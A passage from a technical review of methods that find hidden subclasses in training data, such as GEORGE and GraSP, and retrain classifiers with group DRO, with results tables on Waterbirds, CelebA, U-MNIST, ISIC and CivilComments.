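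This reasoning is less convincing for wrong labels than for damaged images. In one test, Zeng and colleagues flipped the labels of 2% of the Waterbirds images. That would label about 70 landbirds on land as waterbirds, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. Both groups have a land background and a high loss, so their gradients may be similar enough to form a single cluster.

### How GraSP compares with clustering embeddings

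Zeng and colleagues ran k-means and DBSCAN on both representations and compared the clusters with the true subclasses. For Waterbirds, they used embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet and gradients from a logistic regression trained on those embeddings. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of examples that both groupings put together and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. They gave k-means the correct $k=2$ for each class.

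| Data | Clustered representation | K-means | DBSCAN, straight-line distance | DBSCAN, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Features | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic | Gradients | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic, 5% of labels flipped | Features | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, 5% of labels flipped | Gradients | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | Embeddings | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Waterbirds | Gradients | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

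On Waterbirds, the representation made more difference than the algorithm. DBSCAN failed completely on the embeddings and k-means partly recovered the subclasses, but with gradients all three options scored within 0.03 of one another. K-means did best on the clean synthetic data, and DBSCAN was less affected by the flipped labels.

Better clusters didn't always produce a better classifier. The next table gives the worst-subclass accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments after group DRO on the clusters. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not, and its subclasses depend on whether a comment mentions a protected identity. Only group DRO in the last row used true subclass labels.

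| Method | Waterbirds: Rand index | Waterbirds: accuracy | CivilComments: Rand index | CivilComments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 60.8% | | 46.6% |
| GEORGE | 0.28 | 75.2% | 0.14 | 59.0% |
| DBSCAN on embeddings | 0.04 | 14.2% | 0.21 | 60.6% |
| GraSP | 0.75 | 68.5% | 0.26 | 68.0% |
| True subclass labels | | 86.7% | | 69.4% |

GraSP beat GEORGE by 9 points on CivilComments but lost by almost 7 on Waterbirds, even though GraSP's clusters there matched the subclasses much better by Rand index. This may be because the Rand index mostly reflects how the common subclasses are grouped, since they supply most of the pairs. A cluster that mixes nearly all the rare images with many common ones lowers the index, but group DRO can still use it to give the rare images more weight.

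A bad clustering can greatly reduce accuracy. Using DBSCAN to cluster the embeddings gave an accuracy on Waterbirds 47 points below that of ERM. DBSCAN may have discarded many of the rare images as outliers, leaving group DRO few to learn from.

The evidence for GraSP's resistance to outliers is weaker. On the synthetic data, its worst-subclass accuracy was 80.0% with and without flipped labels, while ERM's fell from 66.7% to 53.3%. But these percentages are all consistent with a worst subclass of 15 test points, so GraSP's lead on the clean data would be only two more test points classified correctly. On the contaminated version of Waterbirds, the reported accuracies of GEORGE and GraSP, including the averages, are identical to their CivilComments results. The Waterbirds figures are probably a copying error, because their averages are about 90%, while ERM and other methods average about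 96% on that dataset.

Zeng and colleagues tested how sensitive GraSP is to its settings, which Sohoni and colleagues did not do for overclustering. They varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.7 and $m$ from 5 to 100 on Waterbirds and report that the clusters and the worst-subclass accuracy were fairly stable. They acknowledge that GraSP squeezes all the correctly classified examples together, so it can't find subclasses among them. This matters little for worst-subclass accuracy but makes GraSP less useful for exploring a dataset.

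### Recent comparisons on the same embeddings

*AIA²* (2026) provides the closest recent comparison. It generates extra training text for subgroups on which a classifier does badly, and finds those subgroups with Leiden, an algorithm that links similar examples in a graph and looks for densely linked communities. Replacing Leiden with k-means gave comparable results on classification tasks but clearly worse results on recognizing names in text. DBSCAN was less stable, probably because the density of the examples varies and a single neighborhood radius $\varepsilon$ can't suit all of them.

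HDBSCAN, a later version of DBSCAN, addresses this by considering many densities at once, and the user sets only a minimum cluster size. Three studies from 2026 compare it with k-means on other problems:

- *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) clusters embeddings of robot movements. In seven of eight comparisons, HDBSCAN's agreement with the true tasks was within 0.10 of k-means' on a scale from 0 to 1. In the eighth, it found only 4 of the 10 tasks and scored 0.18, compared with 0.48 for k-means. When additional training had separated the tasks better, both algorithms scored 0.86 on the same data.
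- *TaxCE* (2026) groups written feedback by topic. HDBSCAN had the best silhouette score, 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a form of k-means and 0.29 for DBSCAN. It also led k-means by only about one point on measures of the final result, provided that the number of clusters for k-means was well tuned.
- *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026) looks for communities in artificial networks. K-means did well when the communities were very distinct, and HDBSCAN did slightly better with a moderate amount of noise.

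No algorithm is best in every case. In both the robot and Waterbirds results, the choice of algorithm matters most when the embeddings separate the groups poorly. These three studies score recovery over all the groups together and don't retrain a classifier, so an algorithm could do well in them and still miss a subclass as small as the waterbirds on land.

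## How closely the clusters match the true subclasses

To see how well GEORGE recovers rare subclasses, Sohoni and colleagues took each poorly performing subclass in turn and examined the cluster that matched it best. For a subclass $S$ and a cluster $K$, they computed

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|K \cap S|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|K \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision is the share of the cluster's examples that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass's examples that are in the cluster. Neither measure is very informative alone. For example, a cluster containing the whole class has a recall of 1, but its precision is only the subclass's share of the class. A randomly chosen cluster has the same precision on average, whatever its size, so that share is the baseline for precision.

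| Dataset | Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs that reached both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| U-MNIST | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| CelebA, BiT embeddings | Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |
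| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| ISIC | Benign, biopsied | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

The precision and recall values are thresholds, and the last column gives the share of runs with a cluster above both. Sohoni and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds, or five on CelebA. On U-MNIST, two of the ten runs had no such cluster for the 8s. The figures describe the training images, and the researchers needed the true subclass labels to pick the matching cluster. A developer without those labels would have the same clusters but wouldn't know which one matched the subclass.

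The low recall for ISIC images without a patch is mostly harmless. GEORGE often splits this subclass into several clusters, and merging them gives precision above 0.99 and recall above 0.97. According to Garg and colleagues' counts for the ISIC training set, the share of benign images without a patch is 57%, not 48%, but the clusters are nearly pure with either figure.

### Impure but enriched clusters

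A precision of 0.19 means about four out of five images in the cluster are not waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, of which 56, or 5%, are on land. The cluster contains 51 of these, a recall of 0.91, and about 268 images in all. The other 217 or so are waterbirds on water, about a fifth of that subclass. Only five of the roughly 845 waterbirds outside the cluster are on land.

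The cluster is therefore impure, but waterbirds on land make up 19% of it, compared with 5% of the whole class. This gives the subclass more influence on the average loss that group DRO uses. With the losses from the earlier example, that average is 0.42 over the cluster, compared with 0.15 over the whole class.

The same arithmetic for the other rare subclasses, using the training counts from Garg and colleagues, gives clusters of very different quality:

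| Subclass | In the whole class | In a cluster at the thresholds | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 of 1,113 | 51 of 268 | 3.8 times |
| Landbirds on water | 184 of 3,682 | 171 of 519 | 6.6 times |
| Digit 8 | 234 of 19,093 | 173 of 321 | 44 times |
| Blond men | 1,387 of 24,267 | 1,221 of 8,718 | 2.4 times |
| Blond men, BiT embeddings | 1,387 of 24,267 | 943 of 1,014 | 16 times |

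The ordinary CelebA cluster is the weakest match. It contains more than a third of the blond faces, and about 7,500 of its 8,700 images show women. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that their default clustering identifies CelebA's subclasses poorly. The BiT cluster misses more of the blond men but includes only about 70 women. In the non-blond class, where the sexes are nearly balanced, the BiT clusters separate men from women with about 95% accuracy.

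Part of the impurity on Waterbirds comes from where the algorithm cuts the loss component. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network with the same strong weight decay that GEORGE uses for its first network. It classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land (35.7%), the worst subclass. It therefore made about 115 errors, 36 of them on waterbirds on land. If GEORGE's first network behaves similarly, it classified most of the 268 images in the cluster correctly. A cluster of the errors alone would have a recall of only 64%. Extending it to images near the decision boundary raises recall to 91% but adds many waterbirds on water.

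*Just Train Twice* (2021) also relies on an impure set of images, the first network's errors. Across four datasets, this error set contained 67.1% to 96.9% of the worst subclass (86.4% on average), and the subclass was much more common there than in the training data. When the researchers replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with another from the same subclass, worst-subclass accuracy fell by only 0.7%. The subclass proportions mattered much more than the particular images, which suggests that an enriched cluster can work without capturing exactly the right images. But the experiment left the proportions unchanged, so it doesn't show how much enrichment is enough.

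Sorting images only by whether they are classified correctly, as neural classification trees do, isolates some subclasses about as well as GEORGE. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the hard leaf of the correct class received 74.4% of waterbirds on land, 82.2% of landbirds on water, 73.3% of blond men and 71.4% of 8s. They report recall but not precision, though they also give the share of each common subclass that stays in the easy leaf. If the rest all went to the hard leaf and the subclasses had their training proportions, precision would be 27% for waterbirds on land, 36% for landbirds on water and 15% for blond men. These precisions are close to or slightly above GEORGE's thresholds, at a lower recall.

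The same calculation gives only 6% for the 8s, compared with GEORGE's 54%. The 6% is low because about 14% of the other high digits leave the easy leaf, and they greatly outnumber the 8s. GEORGE clusters two UMAP coordinates on this dataset, so it can group the 8s by how they look even when the network classifies them correctly.

A group can also be enriched for the wrong attribute. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how closely the groups found on CelebA followed each labelled attribute, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 for unrelated attributes and 1 when one determines the other. They compared SPARE with Just Train Twice and with EIIL, which infers a split of the training data from a trained network's predictions. The groups from Just Train Twice and EIIL mainly followed hair colour, which is already known because it is the class label. SPARE's groups mainly followed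 sex. GEORGE's clusters can't follow the class label because it clusters each class separately, but they can still follow some other attribute that has little to do with the labelled subclasses.

### Subclasses that nobody had labelled

Some of the mismatch with the labelled subclasses comes from finer distinctions that the labels leave out. In 60% of the U-MNIST runs, GEORGE split the digit 7 into two clusters by handwriting style. One was small and consisted mostly of 7s with a bar through the stem. Accuracy on this cluster was below 90%, compared with about 98% overall for the ERM network.

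The discovery on ISIC matters more in practice. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE divided the benign images without a patch into distinct clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues could identify this cluster because the image archive records how each diagnosis was confirmed, which is information GEORGE did not have.

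The ERM network's AUC was 0.957 over all images, 0.922 for benign images without a patch, and 0.875 for biopsied benign images. The overall figure therefore overstates the network's performance on the lesions that doctors also find difficult.

This affects how a clinic should set the threshold, the score above which it refers a lesion for further examination. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network detects, but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a clinic tests the network on 1,000 benign images, of which 520 have a patch, 250 have neither a patch nor a biopsy, and 230 were biopsied. It chooses a threshold that produces 100 false alarms, a rate of 10%. If none of them come from images with a patch, the rate among the other 480 images is 21%. If 70 of them come from biopsied images, the rate in that group is 30%.

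Patients at the clinic won't have coloured patches beside their lesions, so the clinic will see more false alarms than it planned for. If it raises the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 10%, it will miss more cancers than the overall test results suggested. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a threshold based on the overall results would make sensitivity on the biopsied subclass much lower than intended. Sensitivity isn't defined for that subclass, which contains only benign images, but the risk they describe does arise when the clinic raises the threshold to control false alarms. They conclude that the right threshold depends on the cluster, but a separate threshold for each benign cluster would be hard to apply, because the clinic doesn't know in advance whether a new lesion is benign.

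Some extra clusters are unimportant. GEORGE also often separated the ISIC images with a patch by the patch's colour, which has no diagnostic value. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a person must still review the results of clustering, although the method depends less on that person noticing the subclass beforehand. A cluster may also consist of labelling errors. Sohoni and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of examples whose labels are known to be correct, because very few of those examples should fall into a cluster of mislabelled training images. Without such a set, a developer can inspect a few typical images from each cluster, which is much faster than looking through all the training data.

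*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) aims to make this review easier. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified validation images by their concept scores, using a Gaussian mixture, and describes each cluster by the concepts whose predicted values most affect an image's cluster membership. It ranks a cluster higher for review if its members have similar concept scores and the network mistakes them for the same class, and it penalizes very small clusters.

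This gives a reviewer a description that GEORGE doesn't provide, but the network needs concept labels for training, so the method replaces one kind of missing label with another. Agreement on the mistaken class also carries little information in a two-class task, because every misclassified benign lesion is called malignant.

### Worst-cluster accuracy as an estimate

A developer can measure a network's accuracy on each cluster without any true subclass labels. If $\tilde z$ is the cluster assigned to an example, worst-cluster accuracy is

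$$\min_{k}\ \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid \tilde z = k\right]$$

This is the formula for worst-subclass accuracy with clusters in place of subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues compared the two for an ERM network:

| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst true subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| ISIC (AUC) | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.922 (no patch), 0.875 (biopsied) |

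The estimate is too high by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 16.4 points on CelebA. It is still much closer to the true value than overall accuracy is, and it would alert a developer to a serious problem. On ISIC, the estimate falls between the AUCs of the two subclasses and is closer to the AUC for biopsied images, a subclass the researchers had not originally labelled.

Cluster accuracy overestimates the accuracy of the worst subclass because the clusters also contain examples from other subclasses. If a cluster's members were typical of their subclasses, its accuracy would be a weighted average of the subclass accuracies, and so no lower than the worst of them. A cluster of 19% waterbirds on land, at 63.3% accuracy, and 81% waterbirds on water, at, say, 97%, would have an accuracy of about 91%. The measured accuracy is only 76.8%, so the waterbirds on water in the cluster must be harder to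 classify than most. If the cluster has the same composition in the test data, the network classifies only about 80% of them correctly. The same calculation for CelebA gives about 59% for the blond women in the cluster.

The loss component selects difficult images even if they have nothing else in common. This makes the estimate less optimistic, but a class with no hidden subclasses can then have a cluster with low accuracy. A gap between overall and worst-cluster accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden subclass.

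The estimate also depends on how common the rare subclass is in the validation data. GEORGE's Waterbirds cluster contains 91% of the waterbirds on land and about 21% of those on water. If half of the validation waterbirds were on land and the cluster captured the same shares, its precision would rise from 19% to 82%. The Waterbirds validation set does have this balance, but Sohoni and colleagues reweight it by default to match the training data. They found that worst-cluster accuracy was closer to the true worst-subclass accuracy without the reweighting. A developer whose validation data is as skewed as the training data can expect a more optimistic estimate, like the reweighted one.

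The estimate is too low when a cluster isolates images that are harder than the worst labelled subclass. On U-MNIST, the crossed 7s pull it below the true figure. The network does perform worse on crossed 7s, so this is an error only if they shouldn't count as a subclass. On CelebA, clusters from BiT embeddings gave an estimate of 33.9% for the ERM network, compared with a true value of 40.3%. The U-MNIST runs with 100 clusters per class suggest that very small clusters can also lower the estimate by chance.

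An estimate can get the level of accuracy wrong and still rank networks correctly, and the ranking is what matters when GEORGE uses the estimate to choose a saved version of the retrained network. The label-free measure that Garg and colleagues use averaged 70% on the CelebA validation images for trees with two leaves per class, while worst-subclass accuracy on the test images was 86.1%. On coloured MNIST the estimate was too high, at 79% against a true value of 72.3%. The earlier rank correlations showed that on both datasets the measure put the saved versions in nearly the same order as true worst-subclass accuracy did. On ISIC the correlation was weaker, at 0.71.

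Worst-cluster accuracy is less reliable for judging how much a repair helped. On CelebA it rose by 14.1 points after GEORGE's retraining, close to the true gain of 13.4 points. On Waterbirds it rose by only 1.5 points, from 76.8% to 78.3%, while true worst-subclass accuracy rose by 12.9 points. The Waterbirds estimate was far too high for the ERM network but only 2.1 points too high for the retrained one, so a developer relying on it would have seen almost no benefit from retraining.

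## Retraining with group DRO on the clusters

In its last step, GEORGE trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. The clusters are impure, so the result depends on how group DRO weights them and which saved version of the network the developer keeps.

### The algorithm

Group DRO minimizes the largest average loss over $m$ groups. The group with the largest loss changes during training, and a small batch of images gives only a rough estimate of each group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrite the maximum as a weighted average, and adjust the weights along with the network:

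$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, R_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $R_g$ for the average loss on group $g$. The two forms are equivalent, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term. Training starts with a set of weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
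2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

In practice, the algorithm does this with batches of examples. Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and the loss stays at 2 on one group and 0.05 on another. If the two start with equal weights, the first group's weight is about 7 times the second's after 100 draws from each, and about 350 times after 300. Normally the network learns the first group, so that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing relative to the others. If the network can't learn the group, the weight keeps growing.

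Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which concentrated at each step on the group with the worst average loss, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts weight between groups gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global one. Their bound on the error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ but grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so with ten times as many groups, the same guarantee takes at least a hundred times as many steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a loose argument against splitting classes into very many clusters.

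A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often and keep the group weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so the MultiNLI groups are defined by the label and whether such a word appears. The table gives worst-subclass accuracy.

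| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of the groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling gets most of group DRO's gain on the two image datasets but does worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Groups with the same weight can differ in how hard they are to fit. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

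The groups in these experiments are the true subclasses. Group DRO with the true subclass labels is called oracle group DRO, and it is the usual reference point for methods without those labels. Another training method or a different division of the data could still do better.

Sohoni and colleagues change GEORGE's objective for the skin lesion dataset. Malignant images are rare, and an ERM network classifies them much less accurately than benign ones, so plain group DRO would mostly reduce the loss on the malignant class, even though the score on this dataset depends on the benign subclasses. They instead compute one loss for each benign cluster, averaged over that cluster and all the malignant images together, and minimize the largest of these losses.

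### Why the new network needs strong regularization

A large network can fit every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, and so is their maximum, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that under standard settings both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of even the worst training group correctly. The failures appeared only on new images. The remedy is to stop the network from fitting everything, either with a much stronger weight decay or by ending the training early (after one epoch for the image networks). The table gives worst-subclass accuracy on the test sets:

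| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In the first row, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but did not improve results on CelebA, although Sagawa and colleagues summarize the row as no improvement. On the sentence pairs, early stopping raised group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%, but stronger weight decay didn't help.

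Strong regularization makes ERM less accurate on the rare subclass. The network can no longer fit every example, and training with ERM fits the rare ones worst because they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO gives up a little accuracy on the common subclasses instead. GEORGE's second round of training is risky because group DRO needs strong regularization to work, even with good groups. If the groups are uninformative, the new network would probably behave like a strongly regularized ERM network, which does worse on the rare subclass than an ordinary ERM network.

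### The group-size adjustment

Even a strongly regularized network generalizes less well from small groups. In the Waterbirds experiment with strong weight decay, the training accuracy of group DRO exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

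$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{ R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The developer chooses the constant $C$. The added term doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it affects training only through the group weights, which now favour small groups. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-subclass accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-subclass accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With $C=4$, Waterbirds was overcorrected, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

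The adjustment is less suited to clusters. The GEORGE cluster that captures most of the waterbirds on land has about 268 images, so the same $C$ adds only 0.12 to its loss, less than half of what it would add for the true subclass. The adjustment is too large for very small clusters and would add 0.63 to the loss of a cluster of ten unusual images, which is one reason GEORGE sets a minimum cluster size.

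Sohoni and colleagues took $C$, the weight decay and the learning rate for Waterbirds and CelebA directly from the earlier paper by Sagawa and colleagues, and stress that they used no subclass labels to tune GEORGE. But Sagawa and colleagues chose the $C$ that gave the best worst-subclass accuracy on labelled validation images, so on these two datasets GEORGE benefits indirectly from labels it is meant to work without. A developer with a new dataset would have to choose these settings another way.

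### How impure clusters can still help

Only about 19% of the images in that cluster of 268 are waterbirds on land. Group DRO can still use the cluster, because the weight it gives each cluster changes how much the images in it count. If cluster $k$ has weight $q_k$ within its class, and a share $p_k$ of its images belongs to the rare subclass, the rare subclass makes up $\sum_k q_k\, p_k$ of the class's effective sample.

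Suppose GEORGE divides the 1,113 waterbirds into two clusters. The first has 268 birds, 51 of them on land, and the second has 845, five of them on land. If the clusters get equal weight, waterbirds on land make up about 10% of the class's weight, the average of 19% and 0.6%.

| How the waterbirds are weighted | Share of the effective sample on land |
|---|---|
| Every image equally (ERM) | 5% |
| Two clusters, equal weights | 10% |
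| All the weight on the enriched cluster | 19% |
| The two true subclasses, equal weights | 50% |

With more clusters, the shares would depend on how the algorithm divides the other waterbirds. No choice of weights can raise the share above the precision of the best cluster, however many clusters there are. This limit may explain much of the advantage of BiT embeddings on CelebA, where they produced a far purer cluster of blond men than the ERM embeddings did.

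Even if clustering only doubles or quadruples the share of the rare images, they can dominate the cluster's loss. With the losses from the earlier example (2 on land and 0.05 on water), the 51 images on land account for about 90% of the total loss of the cluster's 268 images. Once group DRO concentrates on this cluster, the network can lower the cluster's loss substantially only by learning to classify the birds on land. The waterbirds on water in the cluster may also help. The first network had difficulty classifying them, perhaps because the water is hard to see, in which case classifying them also requires using features of the bird.

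### The choice of groups

Group DRO can keep most of its gain over ERM when its groups only approximate the true subclasses. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA task without telling group DRO the person's sex. They instead gave it a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four attributes that have little to do with the problem: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these define 64 groups. Worst-subclass accuracy over the four original subclasses was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

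The stand-in does have to be related to the cause of the errors. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the groups systematically, modelling their design on a chest X-ray classifier that did better on one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex hadn't helped the classifier, and later work traced the gap to chest drains and electrode wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

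Their datasets have a class to predict and two binary attributes. One, the spurious attribute, agrees with the class in 87.5% of the training examples. The second has no direct link to the class, but that agreement is 95% in one of its two groups and 80% in the other. Neither attribute is related to the class in the test data. In the chest X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is whether the patient has a pacemaker, and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The other three datasets use digits, CelebA and online comments.

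An ordinary network has a gap of 11.6 points between the sexes on the skewed validation X-rays, so a developer who measured it would naturally use the sexes as groups. Alloula and colleagues tested this and many other groupings with group DRO and with equal sampling. The next table gives the lower of the accuracies on the second attribute's two groups, averaged over both methods and all four datasets.

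| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Spurious attribute and class | 77.9% |
| Spurious attribute agrees with the class, or doesn't | 77.2% |
| Spurious attribute, second attribute and class | 79.2% |

In the X-ray example, grouping by sex did not help the worse-off sex unless the groups also included the pacemaker. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis gained 7.4 points over ERM, and adding sex to those groups gained another 1.3. Giving more weight to one sex leaves the pacemaker nearly as predictive as before, because the pacemaker agrees with the class in at least 80% of cases in both sexes. Grouping by the second attribute or at random lost about a point on average, which is less than the variation between runs. But losses in single experiments could be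 larger. The AUC fell by as much as 0.08 for reweighting methods, and grouping by the second attribute did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments.

Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely any reweighting of the groups could make the training data resemble the balanced test data. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. By their calculation, grouping by the spurious attribute and the class can remove nearly four fifths of the difference, grouping by all three variables can remove all of it, and grouping by the second attribute alone removes none. The absolute correlation between the remaining difference and the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across the datasets and methods. The calculation requires knowing the test distribution, so a developer couldn't use it to compare clusterings in practice.

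The most encouraging result for GEORGE is that two groups, one of examples that follow the spurious correlation and one of examples that don't, did almost as well as the four groups defined by spurious attribute and class. Clustering on the loss component aims at roughly this two-way division. Splitting groups further at random made no significant difference, which agrees with GEORGE's tolerance of moderately too many clusters.

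Group DRO can also help when many of the group labels are wrong. When Alloula and colleagues gave half of the examples a wrong label for their combination of spurious attribute and class, the accuracy in the table was 74.1%, so about half of the gain over ERM remained. If each wrong label was equally likely to be any of the other three, only about 17% of the examples in a group meant for one kind of exception would have been of that kind, which is close to the precision of GEORGE's cluster of waterbirds on land. However, these errors were random, while clustering errors follow some pattern in the embeddings.

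All of this evidence comes from spurious correlations that the researchers built into the data, and most of it involves groups defined by people. In the X-ray example, accuracy would differ greatly between clusters that follow sex, but those clusters would still be useless for retraining. Sohoni and colleagues ran related controls, using group DRO on the two classes and on random groups within each class. On CelebA, these controls did better than GEORGE with its default embeddings, although the paper's main text claims that GEORGE outperforms such baselines.

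### Choosing a saved version without subclass labels

A network's accuracy on the rare subclass changes during training, so it matters which saved version is used. Sagawa and colleagues chose the version using true subclass labels for the validation images. GEORGE uses worst-cluster accuracy instead.

GEORGE's advantage over ERM could therefore come from the new training objective or from a better choice of version. Sohoni and colleagues separated the two by also using true labels to choose the version for both methods. The table gives worst-subclass accuracy on the test set. "Unweighted", which applies only to the first two datasets, means that they didn't reweight the validation set to match the training proportions.

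| Training | Measure used to choose the version | Waterbirds | U-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average accuracy | 63.3% | 93.9% | 40.3% |
| ERM | Average accuracy, unweighted | 60.7% | 94.2% | |
| ERM | True worst-subclass accuracy | 68.8% | 94.5% | 46.3% |
| GEORGE | Worst-cluster accuracy | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% |
| GEORGE | Worst-cluster accuracy, unweighted | 83.3% | 95.7% | |
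| GEORGE | True worst-subclass accuracy | 83.8% | 96.3% | 54.9% |

With perfect information about the validation images, ERM gains 5.5 points on Waterbirds and 6.0 on CelebA. When both methods use that information, GEORGE still leads by 15.0 points on Waterbirds and 8.6 on CelebA, so most of its advantage comes from the retraining. Regularization alone can't explain the lead. GEORGE's new network is more strongly regularized than the ERM network in the table, but regularization made ERM worse. On the skin lesions, no choice of version changed any result by more than half a point of AUC.

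On Waterbirds, using the unweighted validation set brings GEORGE within half a point of the result with true subclass labels, because worst-cluster accuracy on that set is closer to true worst-subclass accuracy. The same balanced images did not improve ERM.

The gain of "up to 22 percentage points" in Sohoni and colleagues' abstract appears to come from this setting, as the difference between 83.3% and 60.7%. They note that training and validation data often have different distributions in practice, but the validation set here is balanced because Sagawa and colleagues could paste any bird onto any background. If its roughly 1,200 images had the training proportions, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land, and a single error would change the accuracy on that subclass by 7 points. The 12.9-point gain with reweighting is therefore a better guide for a developer whose validation data is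 as skewed as the training data, though even this figure comes from a validation set with more of the rare images than such a developer would have.

Retraining roughly doubles the training time, because the second network takes about as long as the first (91 and 90 minutes on Waterbirds). Sohoni and colleagues shortened this by training the second network for fewer epochs, and on Waterbirds and CelebA they obtained more than 70% of the improvement in a total time 1.3 times that of ERM.

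### Mislabelled examples

Group DRO gives more weight to clusters with high loss, which helps rare subclasses but also makes the method vulnerable to wrong labels. The loss of a mislabelled cluster stays high unless the network memorizes it, so the cluster's weight keeps growing.

Sohoni and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by giving a fixed percentage of each subclass the wrong class label. They had to add a step to GEORGE that discards small clusters. With this step, GEORGE beat ERM by 3 points in worst-subclass accuracy on the handwritten digits and by 4 points in AUC on the skin lesions, as long as each class contained fewer mislabelled examples than its smallest subclass. Above that limit, a cluster of mislabelled examples can be larger than a real subclass, so the two can no longer be distinguished by size.

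They didn't try it on Waterbirds or CelebA because the smallest subclasses there are too rare. On Waterbirds, even the 2% of flipped labels in the GraSP test would exceed the limit.

Discarding small clusters can also remove real subclasses from the training data if the size threshold is too high, and small clusters with high loss are the ones GEORGE is designed to find. Sohoni and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from prior knowledge of how common the rarest subclass is, but a developer who doesn't know which subclasses exist will rarely have that knowledge. GraSP is meant to avoid the need to choose a threshold by using the direction of the gradients to separate outliers from rare groups.

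### Replacing the second network with an ensemble

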